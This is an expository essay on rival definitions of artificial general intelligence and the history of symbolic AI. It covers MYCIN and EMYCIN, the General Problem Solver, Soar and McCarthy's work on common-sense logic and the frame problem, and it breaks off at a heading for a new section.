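# What Counts as General Intelligence: Rival Definitions in AI and the Critique of Symbolic AI

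## What the question is and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a broad range of problems. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that gathered more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use a definition of AGI that suits their plans. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition in use.

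### A rule interpreter and a child

MYCIN was a 1970s program that diagnosed infectious diseases. Its builders wrote the medical knowledge as if-then rules and kept it separate from the procedures that applied the rules. They believed the same procedures would work with rules on another subject. In the autumn of 1974, Bill van Melle began to test this. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how he used the service manual of a 1975 Pontiac to write fifteen rules about the car's horn. Under one rule, the relay needs replacing if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp on a certain terminal stays dark. The exercise supported the builders' belief, though it also exposed a few places where the code still used medical terms, sometimes with "organism" standing for "cause".

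People then applied the emptied program, EMYCIN, to other subjects. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes 170 rules that helped engineers choose how to analyse a structure such as an aircraft wing, and 63 rules about bleeding disorders. People supplied the knowledge each time; for the bleeding disorders it came from a third-year medical student. The program could draw conclusions only from the rules it had been given. In a sample session about business problems, the user entered a single rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees needs a large computer. When the user typed in Stanford, with 10,000 employees and an inventory problem, the program replied that it could not reach any conclusion.

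Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught 24 three-year-olds some invented games. In one, "daxing", a block that is half red and half blue serves as a die, and the player may put a block into the matching hole in a styrofoam wall only when blue comes up. An adult explained the game and took turns with the child, and then a puppet called Max arrived. Max just built with the blocks in every trial, but in some he first said that he would dax too, and in others that he would rather build. The children protested significantly more often when he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds, with simpler games, showed a similar pattern less explicitly.

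The interpreter works on any subject for which somebody writes rules in its notation. The child was also given the rules, but by an adult in ordinary speech. After an explanation and a few turns, the child held a newcomer, a puppet, to the rules and saw when they did not apply to him. Nobody had to spell out in advance what should happen if a puppet turned up.

### The basic vocabulary

MYCIN belongs to symbolic AI, which represents facts and goals as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. Under one of the engineering rules, for example, a part may suffer fatigue if it is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 to 30 percent, the relative stress exceeds 0.9, and the load will recur between 1,000 and 10,000 times. A person wrote that rule in a form that people can read. Researchers call a program made of such if-then rules a production system. Its inference engine applies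 the rules to the stored facts, whatever their subject, so the same code that checks the four conditions for fatigue can check conditions about blood or car horns.

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples. To make a spam filter, a programmer collects thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the filter's numbers until it labels most of the messages as people did. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are also built with machine learning. Their training begins with predicting the next piece of a text.

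Generalization means handling cases that differ from those a system was built for or trained on. The spam filter generalizes if it catches a fraud whose wording appears in none of its training messages. It generalizes further if it also catches one in a format that nobody had tried before.

An abstraction is a representation that keeps what many cases share and drops the rest, so that it applies to cases not yet seen. The child's grasp of daxing is an abstraction because it leaves out who is playing. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call such conclusions "agent-neutral" and report that children draw them as quickly as they learn the games.

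A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, consists of unfamiliar video games. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organizers first tested the games on 486 members of the public. Ten people played each game for the first time, without game-specific instructions, and the organizers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the number of actions that the upper-median successful newcomer took. Language-model agents are rapidly closing the gap with people on interactive tests like this, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026).

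Developers also use human examinations as benchmarks, but what those scores mean is less clear. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that gets the same score as a person on the bar exam will not necessarily do what that person could do outside the exam.

### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. He was concerned with machines replacing people in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning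 a battle, because he thought that people, who tire and resist, limited the scale of military production.

Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI designs under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not much love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. It did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel says he heard of only a few years later.

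In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) contrast their subject with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks like playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. The preface opens with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". The editors loosely define AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

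Academic workshops were already using the term "Human-Level Intelligence" in their titles, but the editors rejected it. Many of the designs in their book did not imitate the brain, and people are much better at some tasks than at others, so the editors found it very difficult to say what "human level" would mean for a machine quite unlike a person.

Goertzel had separate objections to "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. The term implied that existing programs were "weak", an odd word for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" usefully recalled the general factor, or g, a statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel admitted that the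 word also overstated what a system could do, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Mitchell traces the new name's appeal to researchers' frustration, after Deep Blue, with colleagues who trained computers for single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the name was "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those who did meaningful work and those who supposedly did not, although work on "narrow" goals such as games later helped the whole field.

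The meaning of AGI has since changed. Mitchell says that common definitions stopped including physical tasks when machines kept failing to handle objects well. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### The questions inside "general"

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft announced that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, showed "sparks" of AGI. In the dispute that followed, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That verdict depends on several questions, and people can agree on some and differ on the rest.

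**Which tasks count?** A definition may cover every problem a computer could in principle solve, everything people can do, or only the work people are paid for. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even the human range is indefinite, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare or how much time and other resources to allow. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She told Scientific American that different problems call for different abilities and that these can conflict, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly.

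**Must the system do the tasks, or learn to do them?** EMYCIN could advise an engineer as soon as it had its 170 rules, but it had not learned any of them by itself. The child could not dax before the experiment but learned to soon after it began. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the case of a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user types in, without any change to its stored numbers. Definitions based on learning do not always make clear whether this counts as learning.

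A system can be called general for its method, its knowledge or its results. EMYCIN is general in its method, because it applies one procedure to every subject. A store of everyday facts that many different programs could draw on would be general in its knowledge. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines generality by results: a system is general if it performs well across a broad range of tasks, whether or not "intelligence" names some fixed, real property behind the performance. A system can be general in one of these ways but not another. A procedure that accepts any subject may solve few problems in it, and a good record on many tasks may come from a bundle of specialist programs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* objects that such a bundle could satisfy definitions that list capabilities, and adds that the list is never complete. Definitions that name one underlying mechanism need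 no list, but the mechanism is often impossible to compute or too abstract to test.

A "prior" is knowledge or an assumption that a system has before it meets a task. EMYCIN's knowledge of aircraft wings came entirely from the people who wrote its rules. The child brought speech, turn-taking and some experience of building blocks. Even the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, rely on a basic understanding of objects and space. What a language model is given includes its training text, the practice tasks its developers chose, and the harness, which is the software that provides its memory, tools and instructions during a test. Some definitions of general intelligence give a system less credit for performance that depends on such help, while others consider only the performance.

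### A map of the definitions

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions by which tasks they cover and by whether a system must be able to do those tasks out of the box or learn to do them. The tasks can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They considered adding subjective understanding as a third dimension but left it out because they know of no test that could show whether a machine has experiences.

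The two founding uses of "AGI" fall in different places on this map. Gubrud wanted machines that do human work, which puts his definition low and towards the human side. Goertzel and Pennachin asked for systems that learn to solve problems nobody had prepared them for, which puts theirs higher up, and they did not define the range of problems by reference to people.

The later definitions spread out further:

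- Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their range is every computable environment, the widest scope on the map, and Goldfeder and colleagues read the definition as one about doing.
- François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. That is a definition about learning, with human-like breadth as its reference.
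- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which means doing what humans can do.
- Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also grade performance against people, though their general systems must be able to learn new skills. They divide systems into narrow and general; Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, replace that division with five degrees.
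- OpenAI's charter speaks of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", so it asks for doing, within the part of human activity that matters economically.
- Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject generality as an aim, want systems that can learn anything important, including things no human can do.

The older symbolic projects are harder to place on the map. The General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s that broke goals into subgoals, was meant to have the widest scope, but Goertzel and Pennachin point out that it involved no learning, which puts it at the bottom of the map. Cyc, a vast hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge, was meant to support all sorts of tasks but does not perform any itself. Critics of symbolic inference hold that it was general only within the domain its programmers had prepared, which is a narrower scope than any of the four on the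 map. Their criticism is about where the generality lay and who had put it there, and the map has no axis for either.

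## Generality as one problem-solving method for every domain

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon separated a program's problem-solving method from its subject matter in their General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS had one set of procedures for setting goals and choosing steps, and people could apply them to logic, trigonometry or a puzzle. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because of this separation. Their design rested on the theory that intelligence is search guided by goals, and that the same search can work in any domain.

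### Symbols and search

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) start from a kind of machine they call a physical symbol system. It holds symbols, which are physical patterns such as the contents of memory cells, and combines them into structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if the machine can use the expression to affect that thing or to behave in a way that depends on that thing. In a chess program, one expression designates the position on the board. Other expressions designate the machine's own processes, which the machine can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to this description.

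Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. They use "general intelligent action" to mean action with the scope of human action. In any real situation, the system behaves in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. They therefore define generality as human in breadth and judge it by what a system does.

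Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, comparable to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work or handled some English. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where symbolic programs modelled what people did and said while they solved problems aloud. They added that no rival theory was nearly as specific. The case for sufficiency had a gap because most of the programs worked in a single domain, and a collection of chess and scheduling programs is not a system that can handle any real situation. Few of the programs reached an expert's level even in their own domain. Newell and Simon hoped to close the gap by finding mechanisms that the programs had in common.

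They proposed heuristic search as the mechanism, which means using a rule of thumb to choose the order in which to try possible solutions. A problem, in their account, consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program could generate numbers blindly and test each one. A better generator compares the equation with the form of an answer, "X = something". It subtracts CX from both sides to remove it from the right, subtracts B to remove it from the left, and divides by A − C. Each step removes a difference between the equation and the form of an answer, so no step is wasted.

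The number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If each step offers *b* choices and the solution lies *d* steps away, the search tree has about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> branches, so ten choices at each of six steps produce a million branches. Newell and Simon held that intelligence consists in avoiding most of that tree. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon thought brute computing power was an unpromising substitute for such selectivity, but it proved good enough in chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov while examining roughly 200 million positions a second.

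### The General Problem Solver

GPS works on problems that a person can describe in terms of objects and operators. Objects are the situations that can arise, such as chess positions or logical formulas. Operators change one object into another, as a legal move changes a chess position. The program detects differences between the current object and the goal object. A table of connections lists the operators that can affect each kind of difference.

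The main technique, means-ends analysis, is familiar from ordinary life. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The school is some distance away, and a car reduces distance. His car won't run without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the staff he needs one, so he telephones.

GPS does this with three types of goal:

- **Transform one object into another.** The program matches the two and picks the most important difference. It sets itself the goal of reducing that difference, and then the goal of transforming the result into the target.
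- **Reduce a difference.** The program looks up a relevant operator in the table and sets itself the goal of applying it.
- **Apply an operator.** The program checks whether the object has the form that the operator requires. If it does not, getting it into that form becomes a new goal.

Each type of goal can lead to goals of the other types, so a few procedures can produce a long solution. GPS avoids looping by using a ranking of the differences from hard to easy. It rejects a subgoal if the new difference is no easier to remove than the current one.

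In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) works through a small logic exercise in which GPS must turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS has twelve operators and six kinds of difference for logic, and it needs sixteen goals to finish.

1. GPS matches the two formulas. R stands on the left in one and on the right in the other. The connective inside the brackets also differs, but GPS ranks a difference in a part below a difference in the whole, so it deals with the position of R first. The table leads it to the rule that lets the two sides of an "and" or an "or" change places. The result is "(not-P implies Q) and R".
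2. The part in brackets has "implies" where the target has "or". The first operator that the table offers for connectives turns "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)", or the reverse. Neither form fits a formula with "implies". To make it fit, GPS would have to change the connective, which is the difficulty it started with, so it rejects that subgoal.
3. The next operator turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". Here A is not-P, the two negations cancel, and the result is "(P or Q) and R".
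4. P and Q are now in the wrong order. GPS uses the swapping rule again, gets "(Q or P) and R", and finds no further difference.

The procedure contains nothing specific to logic. Given the rules of trigonometry instead of logic, GPS proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1 in 33 goals. GPS could also plan by abstraction. It left the connectives and the order of symbols out of a formula, solved the simpler problem, and used that solution as an outline for solving the full one. The programmers, however, had decided what to leave out.

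### What people supplied for each subject

By Newell's approximate count, the part of GPS that referred to no particular subject took up 4,700 words of computer memory, a word being one storage cell. The material on logic took another 2,100. That version of the program covered only one other subject, a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The material on the puzzle took 900 words. GPS's notation for the rules of logic did not suit boat crossings, so the programmers wrote a separate routine for the crossings.

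To add a subject to GPS, a user had to provide its operators, the table of connections, the ranking of the differences, and code that compared two objects and reported how they differed. GPS worked on one subject at a time. When it changed subjects, it cleared the links to the old one's routines and data, and the material it had used for logic did not help it with the river problem.

The 4,700 words were general in the same sense as EMYCIN's interpreter. But the proof went quickly because someone had specified that GPS should look for differences in order and connectives, and had listed the rules that affected them. GPS's builders pointed out that a program could work out the table matching rules to differences by comparing the two sides of each rule, though a person would still have had to choose the differences.

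### Generality against power

The next question was how many subjects one such core could serve. Ernst and Newell treated this as an experiment in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) and, at greater length, in the book *GPS* (1969). They aimed to extend the program's generality, meaning the variety of problems it could take on, while holding fixed its power, meaning how well it solved them.

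They gave GPS eleven tasks. Three were symbolic integration, a proof in formal logic and the parsing of a sentence. The rest were puzzles:

- the missionaries and cannibals;
- a father and two sons who must cross a river;
- the Tower of Hanoi;
- a monkey that must move a box to reach some bananas;
- three coins to turn over;
- the bridges of Königsberg;
- measuring out water with two jugs;
- continuing a series of letters.

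For every task a person wrote out the objects, the operators, the goal, the differences and their ranking.

As the title of the 1967 paper suggests, much of the difficulty lay in representation. When a program integrates a function, the answer is not available beforehand, so the program cannot compare its current expression with a finished one. It needs a description of success, such as "any expression with no integral sign left". The notation has to be flexible enough to represent such goals as well as boats, coins and sentences, but regular enough for the same procedures to find differences and match operators in all of them. The eleven tasks showed that one core could handle a variety of small problems, but not that it could solve large ones.

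Newell and Simon called techniques like means-ends analysis "weak methods", meaning methods for a system that does not know enough to avoid search. They contrasted these with linear programming, which finds the best plan but works only when every constraint is a simple sum. Linear programming may need a lot of computation, but it never branches, and every step leads towards the solution.

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, describes an extreme case on the other side in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986). R. M. Friedberg made an early attempt to represent behaviour as a computer program and improve it by random changes. This representation is completely general, since any behaviour a computer can produce has a program, but the system learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

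Knowledge can restore a program's problem-solving power, but only one domain at a time. Newell and Simon estimated that a chess program would need something like 50,000 stored patterns to play like a master. Those patterns replace a great deal of search in chess, but they don't help with scheduling. The builders of expert systems such as MYCIN accepted this limit and concentrated on giving their programs knowledge of a single domain.

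### Soar

According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind. That work led to Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom starting in 1982.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, want a generally intelligent system to work on everything from routine jobs to very hard open-ended problems, use whatever methods and representations those tasks require, and learn about every aspect of the tasks and its own performance. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, take humans as their model of general intelligence because a single person can pursue a seemingly boundless variety of goals. They built Soar from a few mechanisms that all take part in nearly everything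 it does. When they wanted a new ability, they first tried to get it from those mechanisms.

Every task in Soar is a search through a problem space, which consists of states and operators that lead from one state to another. In the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, a state is an arrangement of the tiles, and an operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Soar keeps all its long-term knowledge in if-then rules, which work as a memory. Every rule whose conditions match the current situation fires, and together these rules retrieve the relevant knowledge, including preferences such as "this move is better than that one". A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to choose.

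Sometimes the preferences do not determine a choice, because Soar has no candidate or has several and no basis for choosing between them. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this an impasse. Soar automatically sets a goal of resolving the impasse, and it can search a new problem space to do so. For example, if three moves are possible in the eight puzzle and Soar has no basis for choosing one, the choice becomes a new problem. An impasse within that problem creates another subgoal. The programmers of GPS fixed its types of goal in advance, whereas any decision in Soar can become a goal. Soar's programmers also did not have to build in each weak method separately, because hill climbing, means-ends analysis and others appear as patterns of behaviour when Soar has the relevant knowledge about a task.

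Soar learns by a single mechanism, chunking, which turns the outcome of a subgoal into a new rule. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) gives a schematic example. Six facts, A to F, are present before an impasse. While Soar works on the subgoal, one rule uses A and B to produce G. Two others use C, D, E and F to produce H and I, and a last rule combines H and I into the result, J. Soar then traces J back to the facts it depended on. A and B led only to G, which was not used to produce J, so the new rule derives J from C, D, E and F alone. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables, so that the rule applies to other objects that fit the same pattern. The next time such a situation arises, the rule produces J immediately and no impasse occurs.

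Laird and colleagues held that a general learning mechanism had to work on every task Soar performed and be able to affect every aspect of its performance. They also looked for transfer, and chunking helped Soar both later in the same attempt at a problem and on related tasks. But some of the rules it created were too broad, and Soar could not recover from such mistakes.

By 1986 Soar had run on about a dozen toy problems, on routine jobs such as simple syllogisms, and on parts of the work done by several expert systems. These included Neomycin, a reworking of MYCIN, and the largest, R1, a 3,300-rule program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Soar reproduced about a quarter of what R1 did. This was a much wider range than GPS had covered, but for the expert tasks Soar's builders deliberately gave it the knowledge that the existing programs used. They also reported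 that Soar could not take on a new task by itself or create a new representation, and that it did not yet interact with an outside environment.

### When learning slowed the system down

Tambe and colleagues measured eight tasks before and after chunking. In the table below, a ratio above 1 is an improvement.

| Task | Rules learned | Total speed-up | Number of actions, before ÷ after | Time per action, before ÷ after |
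|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 0.25 | 6.59 | 0.04 |
| Two queens | 3 | 0.32 | 5.21 | 0.06 |
| Grid | 14 | 0.85 | 13.54 | 0.06 |
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 0.99 | 6.53 | 0.15 |
| Farmer | 14 | 5.04 | 11.09 | 0.45 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 5.16 | 6.20 | 0.83 |
| Water jugs | 11 | 5.22 | 9.13 | 0.57 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 10.27 | 11.59 | 0.89 |

Soar needed far fewer actions in every task after it had learned, but four of the tasks took longer overall than before. With only five new rules, Soar took four times as long to solve the magic square, because each action had become about 25 times slower.

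The time went into checking whether the learned rules applied. Suppose a rule looks for a two-step route from the current position, B, which connects to C, D and E. Soar has to try each of the three as the middle of the route and look for connections onward. If every point had three onward connections, a rule about ten-step routes could send it through 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations. Chunking had removed a search from the problem but added one to the memory lookup. The new search was worse in one respect, because Soar can use what it knows to guide a search through a problem space, but the lookup is a fixed process that it cannot guide or stop.

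Tambe and colleagues propose making the rule language less expressive by not allowing an object to have several values for the same attribute, as B does with its three connections. The work needed to check a learned rule then grows only in proportion to the rule's length, but people have to describe some tasks in a more roundabout way. The restriction doesn't guarantee that a learned rule will be useful, although the tasks they studied suggest that Soar usually benefits. Of the several dozen tasks in the project's history, only these four produced rules that took a lot of work to check.

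Rarity is only limited reassurance to the builders of a system meant to have general intelligence, because they cannot know which tasks it will face. McCarthy had described the same tradeoff more generally. He wrote that every increase in what a language can express makes the programs that reason with it more complicated, while a limited language allows simpler search. Ernst and Newell had tried to make a program handle more kinds of problems without making it less powerful. Soar's builders accepted a less expressive language so that learning would not take more work than it saved.

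### McCarthy's verdict and Soar's answer

McCarthy credited GPS with being the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. But he judged it unsuccessful as a general problem solver for two reasons. First, problems do not in general take the form of turning one expression into another by a set of allowed rules. Second, most of the knowledge people need to solve problems and reach their goals is hard to write down as such rules.

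Soar's design addresses the first objection. McCarthy himself noted that, as he understood the system, its states need not be expressions. A state in Soar can be any arrangement of objects and their attributes, and an operator can be so complex that carrying it out requires its own problem space. Soar still requires every task to be a search for a desired state. This requirement is much weaker, so it also offers less help. Almost any task can be described as getting from one state to another, and describing it that way does not bring a solution much closer.

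The second objection is harder to answer. Soar's rules can hold facts, procedures and memories of past actions, so the form of the knowledge is less of an obstacle than it was in GPS. But chunking only summarizes work Soar has already done with the knowledge it has, and people supplied both that knowledge and the problem spaces. Newell and Simon said in 1975 that nobody yet understood how a system constructs a problem space for a new situation. Eleven years later, the list of capabilities Soar lacked included creating representations. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, writes that Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades and stopped driving research on complex thought in the early 1990s.

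Newell and Simon used a chessboard puzzle to show how much can depend on the way a problem is represented. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off the board, leaving 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them exactly. A program that searches through arrangements of dominoes has an enormous number to try, and all of them fail. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves more squares of one colour than the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the task is impossible. Newell and Simon wrote that they would give high marks for intelligence to a system that switched by itself from searching arrangements to counting colours.

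## Generality as knowledge that any program can use

McCarthy looked for generality in a program's knowledge, whereas Newell and Simon looked for it in a program's method of search. His 1971 Turing Award lecture was about generality, but he could not write it up to his satisfaction and never published it. When he tried again in 1986, he found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". The approach he favoured, which dated from 1958, was for people to write facts about the world as sentences of logic, without deciding in advance what a program would use them for.

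### One fact, many uses

McCarthy's example is the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide. A robot can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain a noise or its absence. For example, someone who hears brakes squeal but no crash can infer that the cars missed each other. If a programmer writes the same knowledge as a procedure, "to make a noise, knock two objects together", the robot can use it only to make a noise.

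McCarthy also expected explicit facts to make programs easier to change, because a small change in behaviour usually corresponds to a small change in belief. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed can take another road without relearning how to drive.

The programs McCarthy knew lacked this generality, and he saw two symptoms. First, a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting all of it, beginning with the data structures. GPS's programmers had met a mild form of this problem when boat crossings did not fit the notation they used for logic. Second, nobody knew how to make a database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use when it needed to. It would cover the effects of moving objects around, what people usually know about their families, and the facts of buying and selling. He called finding a language for this knowledge the key problem of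 generality in AI. Researchers who tried to write common sense in logic kept producing axioms (the sentences from which a program reasons) that were too narrow to reuse.

### What expert systems gave up

MYCIN had many rules for working out which bacterium was making a patient ill. Its notation could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body, or represent any process that takes time. The doctors behind the rules knew these things, and the rules made sense because of them. A program about food safety could have used the same facts, but it could not have got them from MYCIN.

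Production systems usually separate facts from rules. The stored facts are about particular named things, and only the rules contain variables. To apply a rule, the system replaces each variable with a name. Programmers accepted this limit because it made their programs fast. McCarthy used the example of canning to show what they lost.

A sealed container counts as sterile once every bacterium inside has died. Suppose that a bacterium dies when someone heats it, and that heating a jar heats everything inside. A person can then reason as follows:

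1. Take any bacterium in the sealed jar, no matter which.
2. Heating the jar heats that bacterium, so it dies.
3. The argument did not depend on which bacterium it was, so all the bacteria in the jar die.
4. The jar is sealed, so it is now sterile.

The third step needs a quantifier, a logical word such as "all" or "some" that covers things without naming them. A system that only replaces variables with names cannot take that step. It can apply its rule about heat to bacterium 1, then to bacterium 2, and so on, if another part of the program supplies their names. It can therefore sterilize a jar only by killing each bacterium separately, and it could not discover canning or explain why canning works.

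McCarthy granted that most everyday human reasoning seems to involve only particular cases, so an expert system could give good advice for years without running into the limit. The limit mattered when someone needed a new procedure. For that, he thought programs would eventually have to use quantifiers freely and control the resulting search.

### Painting and moving blocks

A common-sense database would need facts about the effects of actions. In the 1960s McCarthy and Patrick Hayes developed the situation calculus to express them. A situation is the state of the world at a moment, and `result(e, s)` is the situation that follows when event *e* happens in situation *s*. Two of McCarthy's axioms describe what happens when someone moves or paints a block:

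- `clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l`. If block *x* has nothing on top of it, place *l* is free and *x* is not too heavy, then *x* is at *l* after the move.
- `colour(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c`. After someone paints *x* with colour *c*, that is its colour.

Suppose someone paints a red block blue and then moves it to the table. The second axiom implies that the block is blue after the painting, but neither axiom implies that it stays blue when it moves. The program needs a further axiom, `colour(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = colour(y, s)`, which means that every block keeps its colour when any block moves. It needs three more to state that moving one block leaves the others where they are, that painting a block does not move anything, and that painting one block does not change the colour of the others.

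These are called frame axioms, and two actions and two features require four. A hundred actions and fifty features could require 5,000. Writing them all would be tedious but possible if the list were fixed, but people will keep adding actions and features to a database meant for every program. Somebody who adds temperature has to go back and state whether painting, moving and every other action affects it, so the description of an action is never finished. This difficulty, known as the frame problem, means that a small addition again forces people to revise what they have already written, which logic was supposed to prevent.

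The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition under which an action works or a rule holds. An axiom that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins and dead birds. A careful author might include both and still miss a bird whose feet are encased in concrete. The axiom about moving blocks has the same weakness, because it covers weight and free space but not, for example, glue.

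There was also a practical difficulty, because the theorem provers of 1969, programs that derive the consequences of axioms, could not control their search and ran too slowly. Researchers responded with STRIPS, a planning system that used logic only within a single situation and handled change by adding and deleting sentences. The facts had to be chosen carefully, because if the program failed to delete a sentence that an action had made false, the database would contain a contradiction. STRIPS was more practical than the situation calculus but, in McCarthy's judgement, much more specialized.

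### Reasoning by default

In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If "this bird can fly" follows from a program's facts, it still follows after someone adds that the bird is a penguin and so can't fly, and the program's facts then contradict each other. Non-monotonic reasoning, which researchers formalized in the late 1970s, allows new information to cancel a conclusion. For example, the rule might be that a bird can fly unless something about it is abnormal, and the program assumes only the abnormalities that follow from the facts it is using.

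McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses a predicate `ab` for "abnormal". He rewrote the axioms about location like this:

- `¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) → loc(x, result(e, s)) = loc(x, s)`. Unless something is abnormal in the first respect, an object stays where it is, whatever happens.
- `ab(aspect1(x, move(x, l), s))`. Moving an object is abnormal in that respect.
- `¬ab(aspect3(x, l, s)) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l`. Unless something is abnormal in another respect, a move succeeds.

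The axioms don't imply that painting is abnormal in the first respect, so the program concludes that a painted block stays where it is, without needing an axiom about painting and location. If someone later thinks of glue, they can add one sentence that makes a glued block abnormal in the other respect, without changing the old axioms. The program then stops concluding that moving a glued block succeeds.

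This increased generality because people could extend the description without rewriting it. But Vladimir Lifschitz had already shown that circumscription needed improvement. McCarthy admitted that the common-sense database "still seems elusive" even with such reasoning, because whenever he settled on some axioms, he could think of situations where they did not apply.

McCarthy gives the example of "The book is on the table". A critic can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before "on" makes sense there. For each answer, the critic can propose a more general setting in which it fails. "There simply isn't a most general context," McCarthy concluded. Even if someone could keep making the axioms more general, they would become too long for ordinary use, since people find it convenient to leave out the time and say "the table" without specifying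 which one.

His suggested solution was to make contexts part of the logic. The sentence `holds(p, c)` means that *p* is true in context *c*. For example, Watson is a doctor in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories but could be a baritone psychologist in an opera. Narrower contexts inherit facts from wider ones unless somebody states an exception. Facts also carry over to wider contexts by default. He had not worked out how the two kinds of inheritance differ, and he called the proposal "unpleasantly vague".

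A program can reuse a fact from such a database only where the fact's context applies. Many programs can still use the database, but each needs a way to tell which contexts apply to its problem.

### The claim that breadth is enough

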